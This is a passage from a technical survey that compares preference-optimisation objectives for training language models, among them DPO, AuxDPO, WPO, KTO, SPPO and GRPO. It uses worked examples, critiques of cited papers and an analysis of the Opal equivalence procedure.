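Their correction is constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which is unrelated to the contrastive method with the same abbreviation. It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to γ times the average log-probability margin in the dataset. As written, this objective has no maximum, because the bonus grows without limit as the probability of y− approaches zero, while the reward and the KL penalty stay finite.

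The loss they derive from it is well defined. It is ODPO's loss, −log σ(Δ − t), with a different target for each pair:

t = γ(1/π_ref(y+ | x) + 1/π_ref(y− | x))

Yang and colleagues prove that the trained policy favours the preferred response in every pair if γ is large enough. If the two responses in the example are the only ones, their bound gives a threshold of γ = 0.023. But they assume that the best margin is the reward gap plus t. With Bradley-Terry labels, the target also applies to the 27% of labels that favour y−, so the best margin is smaller than that. At γ = 0.023 the optimal policy still favours y− by 0.44 in log-probability, and the two responses become equally likely only at γ = 0.037.

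The formula also produces enormous targets for ordinary text. A response with a reference log-probability of −45 has an inverse probability of about 3 × 10¹⁹. Any γ between 0.1 and 0.4 would then have practically the same effect, but Yang and colleagues report results that vary over this range. Their experiments therefore presumably rescale the probabilities.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares its answers with a baseline's. The length-adjusted win rate was 26.6% for their method, 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts, the figures were 32.6%, 30.0% and 28.9%, though the 90% confidence intervals for their method and SimPO overlap.

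With β = 0.1, their condition failed on 45.5% of the training pairs, which they present as the share on which DPO and RLHF have different objectives. But the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-probability margins had a standard deviation of 46.7. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs where the reference policy assigns the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one, which can happen just because the preferred response is longer.

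In another experiment they made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on dispreferred responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for their method. These results are good evidence that a target margin helps when the reference policy is poor. The experiment does not test whether DPO departs from RLHF, because it included no policy trained by reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning.

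### When the policy class does not contain the optimum

The methods differ when the policy cannot represent π\*. For this case, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels and exact minimisation, DPO chooses the implicit reward whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones. The distance is a sum of KL divergences over the pairs, weighted by the number of comparisons for each pair. If some policy in the class fits every probability exactly, the weights do not matter. Otherwise, they determine which pairs DPO fits more closely.

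The example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces them with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making b more likely always makes a less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third.

Suppose most comparisons are between a and c. Annotators usually prefer a, so DPO raises θ to fit them, and this lowers the probability of b, the best response. The results for β = 1 are:

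| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between a and c, 5% for each other pair | 54% | 16% | 30% | 0.87 |
| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

So DPO can make the policy worse than the reference policy, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Changing only the mix of comparisons reverses its ranking of a and b. Gopalan and colleagues derive their results for large β, where implicit rewards are approximately linear in the policy's parameters. In this example, the implicit rewards are exactly linear, apart from a term shared by all three responses, so the reversal happens at any β.

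The last row assumes that the first stage has learned the true reward. If the reward model had the same single parameter as the policy, it would learn the same compromise as DPO, and reinforcement learning would produce DPO's policy. The two-stage pipeline does better here because its reward model is more flexible than its policy.

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not alter the RLHF solution near the reference policy. In the example, AuxDPO can raise or lower the rewards of a and b together. If it raises both by 1.5, the policy has to represent only the remaining −0.5 for a and 0.5 for b. It can do this with θ = −0.5/β, and every preference probability then fits.

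AuxDPO closely matches RLHF only when β is large. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050 and RLHF gives θ = −0.053. At β = 1, AuxDPO gives −0.50, about half of RLHF's −0.995.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many disciplines. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO. This comparison also did not include a policy trained with two-stage RLHF, so it does not show whether AuxDPO improved accuracy by moving closer to the RLHF solution.

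### When the reward class is the weaker one

DPO has the advantage when the reward model is restricted instead. Suppose the reward can depend only on length, and the two responses in the β = 0.5 example are equally long. Both responses then get the same reward, so reinforcement learning leaves the log-probability margin at the reference policy's −3, while DPO with an unrestricted policy still reaches −1.

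Shi and colleagues work out all four combinations, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the quantity both methods set out to maximise:

| | Reward class contains r\* | Reward class does not contain r\* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π\* | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not contain π\* | RLHF at least as good | equal if the classes match, otherwise either can win |

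Online DPO collects labels on new responses from the policy as it trains. When the reward and policy classes match but neither contains the truth, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, because it can fit the rewards of the responses the policy currently produces. When only the policy class is too small, online DPO sometimes does no better than ordinary DPO.

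Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model, because a language model writes one token at a time and π\* has to take into account, at each step, how the rest of the response is likely to go. The reward class may therefore not be the weaker one, even when the reward model is much smaller than the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy, for example, had 175 billion parameters, about 29 times as many as its reward model.

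Suppose a response has two tokens, and the reward is 1 if the second is correct and 0 otherwise. After the first token A, the reference policy gets the second right 90% of the time, and after B only 10%. With β = 0.5, π\* multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by 4.1, although the reward does not depend on the first token. A reward model only has to check the second token, but the policy also has to learn which first tokens tend to lead to a correct second one.

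Shi and colleagues credit a similar explanation to Swamy and colleagues' *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025): judging a response can be easier than generating a good one. They also cite that paper's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy class is too small.

Shi and colleagues ran their own experiments on GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and used an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. The results match the theory, but they come from one small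 model with weaknesses the experimenters introduced deliberately.

### Support, coverage and sample size

If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, π\* does too, whatever its reward, and DPO's log-ratio for that response is undefined. Language models formally avoid this problem because they give every possible response some probability. But a response that the reference policy produces once in 10¹⁹ samples stays rare under π\* unless its reward advantage is large relative to β. Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to sample that response, so training may never reinforce it, even if its reward is high.

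Missing comparisons can also make DPO and the two-stage pipeline produce different policies. Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and the dataset compares only a with b. The DPO loss determines the ratio of the probabilities of a and b, but it is the same whether the policy produces c 1% or 99% of the time. In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model's estimate for c and the KL penalty together determine c's probability. The two methods can therefore give c very different probabilities even when they give the same ratio between a and b.

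*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that its algorithm can compete with a given target policy as long as the data cover that policy. DPO seems to need the data to cover more of the response space. According to Gopalan and colleagues, Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO requires a global condition, under which no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The three-response example meets this condition with C = 3, but DPO still ranks the responses wrongly, so the condition does not guarantee a correct ranking.

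With finite data, the two methods can differ even if both model classes contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. DPO's implicit reward for that token depends on all d features, because it also reflects what the reference policy is likely to write next. They measure error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true margins on the dataset's n pairs. A reward model constrained to use few features has an error at most of order k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whatever the estimator.

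The gap may be modest in practice. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features matter, and Liu and colleagues list the feature dimension of LLaMA 7B as 4,096. With these figures, and ignoring constants, DPO's error would be 1.6 to 2.9 times the reward model's.

The first bound also requires an estimator that takes a lot of computation. For an efficient estimator, Shi and colleagues prove only an upper bound of order √(k log d / n) on the error. Their lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least of order d², and at that point it is no larger than the efficient estimator's upper bound. The theorem therefore does not show that a practical reward model outperforms DPO, though their experiment suggests that it does. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, labelled for either safety or overall quality, and the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit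 reward on both as the number of pairs fell.

### Exact optimisation

The equivalence applies only to the optimum, so the two methods may differ during training. When all labels for a pair favour the same response, no finite optimum exists, and DPO's final margin depends on when training stops.

Shi and colleagues observed that online DPO performed worse than RLHF even where their theory predicts the same optimum. They gave RLHF the true reward, left the policy unrestricted and multiplied the reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. Online DPO fell further behind as the scale increased. Their explanation is that, with a suitable way of sampling responses, the online DPO objective approximates the KL-penalised reward, but the approximation gets worse when rewards are large or the implicit reward is still far from the true one.

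## Objectives with pair weights, groups or unpaired labels

DPO's loss for a preference pair depends only on that pair's margin, and every pair has equal weight. Several widely used methods do not fit this form. WPO weights each pair by a factor that changes during training. KTO, BCO and SPPO score responses one at a time, and GRPO and RLOO compare each response with a group of responses.

### WPO's pair weights

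Preference data often come from models other than the one in training. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, try to correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The loss of weighted preference optimisation (WPO) for a pair is

−w(y+) · w(y−) · log σ(Δ)

where Δ is DPO's margin and w(y) is the probability of y under the current policy. The weights come from a thought experiment. Suppose we repeatedly drew two responses from the current policy and kept them only if the dataset contained a label for that pair. Each labelled pair would then turn up in proportion to the product of its two probabilities.

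This product is tiny for whole responses, about 10⁻²⁴ (exp(−42 − 13)) in the South African example. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the average log-probability per token, which gives weights of 0.25 and 0.04 and a product of about 0.01. By default they also divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that position, so that responses do not lose weight merely because the policy spreads its probability over many possible answers to a prompt.

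The weight multiplies the loss but does not change Δ, so WPO has the same order as DPO. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO as retaining DPO's relative-margin objective. However, WPO cannot be reduced to a single loss curve averaged over the dataset, because its weight can differ between pairs with equal margins.

The weight is the same whichever response wins, so it does not affect the best margin for a pair taken alone. It changes the optimum only when the policy cannot fit every preference probability. The same is true of the number of comparisons for each pair under DPO.

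Suppose three one-token responses, a, b and c, form a cycle. Annotators prefer a to b 55% of the time, b to c 80% of the time and c to a 80% of the time, and all three pairs are equally common. With β = 1, DPO ranks b above a and predicts that annotators prefer a to b only 33% of the time, because b usually beats c and a usually loses to c. If the reference policy produces c 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between a and b, DPO's scores stay the same, but WPO gives little weight to any pair that contains c. WPO's updates balance when the predicted preference for a over b is 54%, so it ranks a above b.

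Training treats WPO's weights as constants, since otherwise the policy could lower the loss by making both responses improbable. The resulting update is not the gradient of any function, so WPO's formula also isn't a loss in the usual sense. If each response has its own logit, meaning its log-probability before normalisation, then raising the logit of a third response c lowers the probabilities of a and b. This shrinks the update that the pair (a,b) makes to a's logit. If the update were a gradient, changing a's logit would have to change the update to c's logit by the same amount, but this pair never updates c's logit.

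*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) disputes WPO's weights. Responses sampled from a starting policy already appear in the data in proportion to their probability under it, so a correction has to divide the current policy's probability by the starting policy's. WPO omits this division, so its weights are right only if the starting policy was uniform. If the policy has not yet changed and produces one response four times as often as another, no correction is needed, but WPO still gives the more common response four times the weight. Dividing would have been difficult in Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, however, because the responses came from many models, including GPT-4.

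In those experiments, WPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.4% for WPO and 20.6% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was 33.8% for WPO and 28.2% for DPO. These rates are averages over five training runs. On MT-bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten, the two methods' scores were almost equal.

### KTO and BCO: labels for single responses

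Users often rate one answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without seeing an alternative. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), learns from such labels. Write s for the implicit reward of a response, β(L − R). KTO's loss is

- λ_D · σ(z − s) for a response labelled desirable
- λ_U · σ(s − z) for one labelled undesirable

The reference point z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, and training treats it as a constant. The factors λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts.

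Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), which Jung, Han and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the logistic curve instead. Its loss is −log σ(s − δ) for a desirable response and −log σ(δ − s) for an undesirable one. The reference point δ is halfway between the average implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses.

Neither loss contains a margin between two responses, because neither needs a second response. One can still apply them to preference pairs, by labelling y+ desirable and y− undesirable, and ask whether the sum depends only on the margin. It does not. The South African pair has implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. Suppose the policy raises both by 1, taking the probability from other responses to the same prompt:

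| Implicit rewards | DPO loss | KTO loss (z = 0, λ_D = λ_U = 1) | BCO loss (δ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.2 | 0.474 | 0.876 | 1.152 |
| 1.3 and 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.904 | 1.412 |

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) groups KTO and BCO with WPO as methods with pair-dependent weights. But KTO and BCO differ from DPO in a more basic way, because adding a quantity f(x) to the rewards changes their losses even though it cancels from every margin. BCO's reference point would cancel a shift applied to the whole dataset, but not one applied to a single prompt.

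BCO's loss does bound DPO's. If a and b are the implicit rewards of the preferred and dispreferred response, then

(1 + exp(δ − a)) · (1 + exp(b − δ)) = 1 + exp(b − a) + exp(δ − a) + exp(b − δ)

The logarithm of the left side is BCO's loss for the pair. DPO's loss is the logarithm of 1 + exp(b − a), which is always smaller. A low BCO loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, but the minima of the two losses can still rank responses differently.

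If δ is fixed and the policy can set each score freely, BCO's loss is lowest at s = δ + log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of a response's labels that are desirable. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 60% of the time and b to c 95% of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons for these two pairs and none between a and c. Response a wins 60% of its comparisons, while b wins 40% against a and 95% against c, or 67.5% overall. BCO scores a at δ + 0.41 and b at δ + 0.73, so it ranks b first. DPO ranks a first, because its best margin for a over b is 0.41. Splitting the pairs discards the information that b won mostly against a weak opponent. Real thumbs-up data has no opponents, and q measures approval.

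KTO's curve gives a different optimum again. With λ_D = λ_U = 1, the expected loss is q + (1 − 2q) · σ(s − z), which keeps falling as s rises if q is above one half. The best score is therefore infinite for a response with 51% approval and for one with 99%.

### SPPO regresses on a win rate

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues' *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), treats alignment as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that annotators prefer. Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current policy π_t generates several responses to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one, y, would beat a response from π_t. Call this win rate P(y). The next policy minimises

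( log(π_θ(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η(P(y) − ½) )²

averaged over the sampled responses, where η sets the size of the update. A response that wins more than half the time has a positive target for its log-ratio, and one that wins less than half the time has a negative target.

SPPO's loss is not a function of DPO's margin. For example, if two responses have win rates of 0.75 and 0.25 and η = 2, the targets for their log-ratios are 0.5 and −0.5. When the log-ratios equal these targets, the two squared errors add up to zero. If both log-ratios increase by 1, each is 1 above its target, and the sum is 2. DPO with π_t as its reference policy and β = 1 has a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313 in both cases. Gaikwad nevertheless lists SPPO as equivalent to DPO, arguing that SPPO's margin simplifies to DPO's.

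The dependence on the absolute level comes from an approximation. In the game, the ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp(ηP(y)) / Z(x)

so the log-ratio of y should be ηP(y) − log Z(x). DPO removes a similar term by subtracting one response from another. SPPO instead replaces log Z(x) by η/2, which makes it possible to train on one response at a time. Subtracting would have given ρ = η(P(y) − P(y′)) for the difference ρ between the two log-ratios. This is the relation behind IPO's squared loss, with η in place of 1/τ and π_t in place of μ. SPPO is thus closer to IPO than to DPO, apart from the term that fixes the level.

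### GRPO and RLOO

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, the policy generates a group of k responses to each prompt. A reward model or an automatic checker gives each response a reward r. GRPO turns the reward into an advantage,

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to A. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) also uses a group, but subtracts the average reward of the other k − 1 responses and does not divide by anything.

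Gaikwad shows by example that GRPO does not reduce to a fixed margin. Four responses, a, b, c and d, have rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. If the group contains only a and b, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so their advantages are 1 and −1, a gap of 2.0. With all four responses in the group, the standard deviation is 0.438, so the gap between a and b falls to 0.4/0.438 ≈ 0.91. (Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation to 0.45 and gets 0.89.) These standard deviations divide by the group size, k. Dividing by k − 1 instead would change the gaps to 1.41 and 0.79.

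RLOO's gap is easy to derive. If S is the sum of the group's rewards, the advantage of response i is

r_i − (S − r_i)/(k − 1) = (k · r_i − S)/(k − 1)

Subtracting the advantage of response j removes S and leaves (k/(k − 1)) · (r_i − r_j). The gap depends on how many responses are in the group, but not on which ones. The table adds a third group, in which the other two responses have rewards of 0.9 and 0.7:

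| Rewards in the group | GRPO advantages of a and b | GRPO gap | RLOO advantages of a and b | RLOO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 and −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, −0.2 | 1.31 and 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.77 and 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.26 and −1.26 | 2.53 | 0.27 and −0.27 | 0.53 |

Both methods multiply the reward gap by a positive number, so every advantage gap is positive. But b's own advantage changes sign between the two groups of four, so training makes b more likely in one and less likely in the other. Gaikwad treats RLOO as group-dependent in the same way as GRPO. This is right for single advantages, but for gaps it holds only if the group size varies, and developers normally keep that size fixed.

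Within one group, GRPO's gaps are differences of advantages, so they sum to zero around any cycle, but the sum can be nonzero when the gaps come from different groups. In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the reward gap, so the advantage gap is always 2, whether the rewards are 1.0 and 0.0 or 1.0 and 0.999. If a, b and c are compared only in groups of two, the gaps around the cycle are 2, 2 and −2. These add up to 2, so no single set of scores can produce them.

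#### Given rewards and learned scores

These gaps differ from DPO's margin Δ. DPO's margin is a difference between scores that the policy defines, and training aims to change it. The rewards behind GRPO's gap, 1.0 and 0.6, come from outside the policy, and a training step does not alter them. A positive gap in GRPO therefore shows that the reward ranks a above b, but the policy may still rank b above a.

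The advantages correspond more closely to the factor that multiplies each pair in DPO's gradient. Let g+ and g− be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two responses. For one pair, DPO moves the policy in the direction

β · σ(−Δ) · (g+ − g−)

and the factor in front shrinks as the policy learns the pair. GRPO's factor depends on the rewards in the group and does not shrink as the log-probabilities of the two responses move apart.

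### The link between GRPO and DPO in *It Takes Two*

The subtitle of a paper by Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in full *It Takes Two*, is "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO". It concerns tasks such as mathematics problems, where a response is either correct, with reward 1, or wrong, with reward 0. Suppose a group has m correct and n wrong responses, so that k = m + n. The mean reward is m/k and the standard deviation is √(mn)/k, which gives an advantage of √(n/m) for each correct response and −√(m/n) for each wrong one. Averaged over the group, the update is

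(√(mn)/k) · (average g+ − average g−)

The difference of averages equals the average of g+ − g− over all m × n pairs of a correct and a wrong response. GRPO and DPO therefore build their updates from the same differences, weighted by different positive factors. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the same expression and calls the two methods pairwise equivalent up to positive weighting. The derivation leaves out GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy.

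*It Takes Two* shows that GRPO and DPO are both contrastive losses, which is a looser link than its subtitle suggests. The paper defines a contrastive loss as one whose gradient raises the likelihood of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones, with coefficients that depend on the loss. SimPO and ORPO would also qualify, although they can rank a pair differently from DPO. Sharing this form does not give GRPO and DPO the same optimum either. When annotators disagree about a pair, the opposing labels keep DPO's margin finite. The paper's analysis omits GRPO's KL penalty, and without that penalty GRPO keeps pushing the policy towards correct answers as long as it still produces wrong ones.

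This is consistent with Gaikwad's witness, which concerns the size of the factor. Even with rewards of 0 and 1, the gap in advantage between a correct and a wrong response varies with the group, from 2.0 in a group of two to 4.1 when one response in sixteen is correct. But with two reward levels, averaging over groups reduces this variation to a single factor for each prompt. Let p be the policy's success rate on the prompt. In a group of two, a correct response has an advantage of 1 if its partner is wrong and 0 otherwise, which averages 1 − p. In a very large group, its advantage is (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). The corresponding values for a wrong response are −p and −p/√(p(1 − p)). Compared with very large groups, groups of two therefore multiply every expected advantage by √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.01.

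With graded rewards, no such factor exists. If the policy produces Gaikwad's four responses equally often, their average advantages are 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 in groups of two, and 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43 in a very large group. The ratio of the first average to the second ranges from 0.53 for d to 0.88 for c. *It Takes Two* leaves continuous rewards to future work, so its analysis does not cover this example.

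The paper's experiments compared groups of two with groups of sixteen on three models of up to 7 billion parameters, using five mathematics benchmarks. Groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of groups of sixteen, with an eighth of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. The larger groups had higher average accuracy in 19 of the 25 comparisons, usually by a point or two. These results are good evidence that GRPO does not need large groups to estimate a baseline. They do not show whether GRPO behaves like DPO, because the main comparison has no DPO run.

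### When pairing helps if rewards are known

When numerical rewards are available, a reward model can learn to predict either each reward directly or the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, ask when predicting differences leads to better decisions. They analyse only squared losses and leave the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model as an open question.

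The main assumption is that the expected reward equals f\*(x, y) + b\*(x). The model class contains f\*, but b\* can be any function of the prompt, such as how easy it is. Subtracting the expected rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels b\*, just as f(x) cancels from a Bradley-Terry margin.

Without this cancellation, a reward model can learn to prefer the wrong response. Suppose the model is a linear function of response length. One prompt has responses of lengths 1 and 2 with rewards 1 and 0, and another has responses of lengths 5 and 6 with rewards 9 and 8. On both prompts, the shorter response is better by 1. Fitting the four rewards directly gives a slope of +1.8, because the second prompt has longer responses and higher rewards, so the model prefers the longer response on both prompts. Fitting the two differences gives the correct slope of −1.

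For a finite class of models, Lee and colleagues bound the squared error of the learned reward after removing each prompt's average. The bound for direct regression includes twice the misspecification error (the squared distance between the true reward and the closest model in the class), which more data does not reduce. The bound for regression on differences does not include this term. Both bounds also have a term proportional to the largest possible reward. It shrinks as the number of prompts grows under direct regression, but as the total number of labelled responses grows under regression on differences. A larger upper bound does not prove that a method is worse, so Lee and colleagues also construct a problem in which direct regression fails to select the best responses, while regression on differences almost always selects them once there are enough prompts.

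For linear models, neither method is always better. If b\* is zero, taking differences discards information in the absolute rewards. For example, if 1% of responses to a prompt have some feature, only about 2% of pairs differ in that feature, and the other 98% provide no information about its value. Direct regression uses every response. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses each, direct regression did better in every run without a prompt effect, provided that both kinds of response occurred. When informative pairs were rare, regression on differences began to do better as the prompt effect grew.

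Lee and colleagues also tested linear reward models on the internal representations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using three existing reward models in turn as the true reward. They trained on 800 prompts and tested on 200 others, measuring regret as the gap in reward between the selected response and the best available one. With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, differences gave lower regret for all three reward models. At 512 responses, they lowered it by 9.7% to 24.0%. Preference datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt. InstructGPT's contractors, for example, ranked at most nine.

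## Opal and other formal procedures for comparing objectives

Each comparison so far needed its own derivation. Opal is meant to replace these with a fixed procedure that takes an objective's formula and returns either a standard form or a proof that none exists. Madhava Gaikwad of Microsoft proposed it in a single-author preprint, first released in September 2025. To Gaikwad's knowledge, no earlier procedure could prove either that two methods are the same or that they differ. The 2026 version of the preprint keeps the name Opal but changes the rules and several verdicts.

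### The 2025 version

In the first version, every margin has the form

M = (Δf − Δ_ref) · W

Here f is a base score, usually the log-probability, minus any penalties. Δ_ref is an adjustment for the reference policy, and W is a product of positive pair weights. Gaikwad claims that an objective reduces to one score and one weight if and only if Δ_ref is fixed, the penalties are additive, and the weights do not depend on the margin. A JSON file records the parts of each objective, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, shows whether two files match.

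The worked example for DPO has log-probabilities of −1.20 and −1.70 and a fixed Δ_ref of 0.10, so the margin is 0.40. In DPO itself, Δ_ref is the difference between two reference log-probabilities, so it varies from pair to pair and changes sign when the responses are swapped. A fixed Δ_ref acts as a target margin instead, so the file labelled DPO describes an objective closer to CPO with a target of 0.10.

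Real DPO does not meet the condition that Δ_ref is fixed. To show that a varying reference prevents reduction, Gaikwad gives two prompts with the same gap of 0.20 but adjustments of 0.50 and −0.50, which produce margins of −0.30 and 0.70. A reference policy can produce these numbers by favouring the preferred response on one prompt and the dispreferred response on the other. DPO still gives each response a single score, the log-ratio.

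The witnesses for the other two conditions fail too:

- **Penalties.** One penalty applies only when another is zero. The witness shows that no sum of the two with non-negative coefficients gives the same total. But the definitions allow negative coefficients, and they allow any function of the prompt and response as a penalty, including this one.
- **Weights.** A gap of 0.40 receives a penalty of 0.80 and a weight that is 2 for negative gaps and ½ otherwise. Gaikwad gets −0.80 by applying the penalty first and 0.20 by applying the weight first, and concludes that the order of operations can reverse a decision. The 0.20 leaves out the penalty. With it, the result is −0.60, or −0.20 if the weight multiplies the penalty as well, so the decision is the same in either order.

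Before computing the hash, the procedure rescales each objective so that the median size of Δf is 1. It multiplies Δf by a constant c, divides W by c and multiplies β by c. In the DPO example c is 2, so the margin becomes (1.00 − 0.10)/2 = 0.45 and β becomes 2. The input to the logistic function rises from 0.40 to 0.90, and the loss falls from 0.513 to 0.341. The rescaled file therefore describes a different loss from the original.

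#### The appendix experiments

The 2025 version also claims that PPO, the standard pipeline's reinforcement learning algorithm, reduces to DPO when it trains on a reward model. Its argument relies on subtracting the KL divergence from the score as a penalty. But the KL divergence is one number per prompt, so it cancels from the margin, leaving the log-probabilities and no term from the reward model.

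An appendix reports an experiment in support of this claim. When PPO and DPO were set up to have the same hash, the trained models agreed on 99.7% of pairwise decisions. Their margins had a rank correlation of 0.992, and their win rates differed by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 1.2). In a second experiment, a DPO variant whose reference adjustment varied by prompt won 59.1% of comparisons on a targeted set of prompts, compared with 48.2% for ordinary DPO.

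These figures are weak evidence. Gaikwad calls the model "modest" but doesn't name the model or the dataset, or give the number of pairs. The description reads as a plan, with acceptance thresholds and expected outcomes, though a table of results accompanies it. Elsewhere, the preprint describes its demonstrations as toy examples that need no large-scale training, and its list of released code includes no training script.

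The design is also unclear, because PPO learns from responses it samples during training, but the plan has both methods train on the same pairs with the same initialisation, optimiser and random seed. If both runs minimised the same loss, they would agree almost perfectly by construction, and their agreement would provide no evidence about PPO.

### The 2026 version

The 2026 version builds objectives from three operations on a margin between responses y and z:

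- Add increases the margin by φ(y) − φ(z), for some function φ of the response.
- Reweight multiplies the margin by a factor.
- Link applies a function g to the margin.

An objective is reducible if its margins are differences of scores, its weights depend only on the prompt, and its link is strictly monotone. The condition on weights is stricter than in the 2025 version, which allowed weights to differ between pairs.

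A reducible objective has a canonical form consisting of a weight s(x), a link g and a score Φ that sums to zero over all responses to a prompt. An irreducible objective should have a witness, such as three responses with a non-zero cycle sum, two pairs with different weights at the same prompt, or one pair whose margin changes with the other responses in its group.

For a DPO example, suppose the South African prompt has a third response, "I don't know", with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −21 under the reference policy. The margin between the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers is initially their difference in log-probability under the policy, −29. Adding each answer's negative reference log-probability to its score raises the margin by 34, to 5. Reweighting by β = 0.1 reduces it to 0.5, and applying the logistic link gives a loss of 0.474.

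The three implicit rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, so the margins around the cycle are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. These margins sum to zero and every pair has the same weight, so DPO passes. Its hash is 509dff3aee. If the three responses were the only possible ones, subtracting the average reward would give canonical scores of 0.233, −0.267 and 0.033.

Nobody can average over every possible text, so in practice Opal compares formulas rather than tables of scores, and its result is reliable only if the formulas entered are correct. In the worked example that puts SPPO in DPO's class, Gaikwad states that SPPO's margin is DPO's "after simplification" and runs the procedure on that margin. Opal therefore compares DPO's formula with itself. As the previous section explained, SPPO's actual loss fits each log-ratio to its own target, so the error is in the margin entered, before Opal's first check.

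### The verdicts

Gaikwad applied the 2026 version to 33 methods and classified 25 as reducible. These 25 have 14 canonical forms between them. Ten methods, including DPO, share one form, and the other 15 are spread over 13 forms, so at least 11 methods have a form to themselves. The remaining eight methods are irreducible or out of scope:

| Verdict | Methods | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| reducible | DPO, SPPO, Nash-MD, SimPO, ORPO, IPO, ListNet, ListMLE and others | all three conditions hold |
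| irreducible | KTO, WPO, BCO | weights depend on the pair |
| irreducible | GRPO, RLOO | weights depend on the group |
| out of scope | RTO | works on single tokens |
| out of scope | PPO on a reward model, ReMax | policy-gradient methods without explicit pairs |

Nash-MD, like SPPO, comes from game theory. ListNet and ListMLE rank whole lists of search results.

Some of these verdicts contradict the 2025 version. That version classified PPO on a reward model, which is now out of scope, as equivalent to DPO. It classified ORPO as reducible only if an "offset" stayed the same across prompts, although ORPO's pairwise term has no such offset. It classified KTO and GRPO as reducible if their weights did not depend on the margin.

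ListMLE does not fit the form that Opal requires, in which a link acts on one margin at a time. For three responses with a ranked first, part of its loss is

log(1 + exp(−Δ(a,b)) + exp(−Δ(a,c)))

The effect of one margin on this term depends on the size of the other, so no sum of separate penalties for the two margins can reproduce it.

### Errors in the 2026 version

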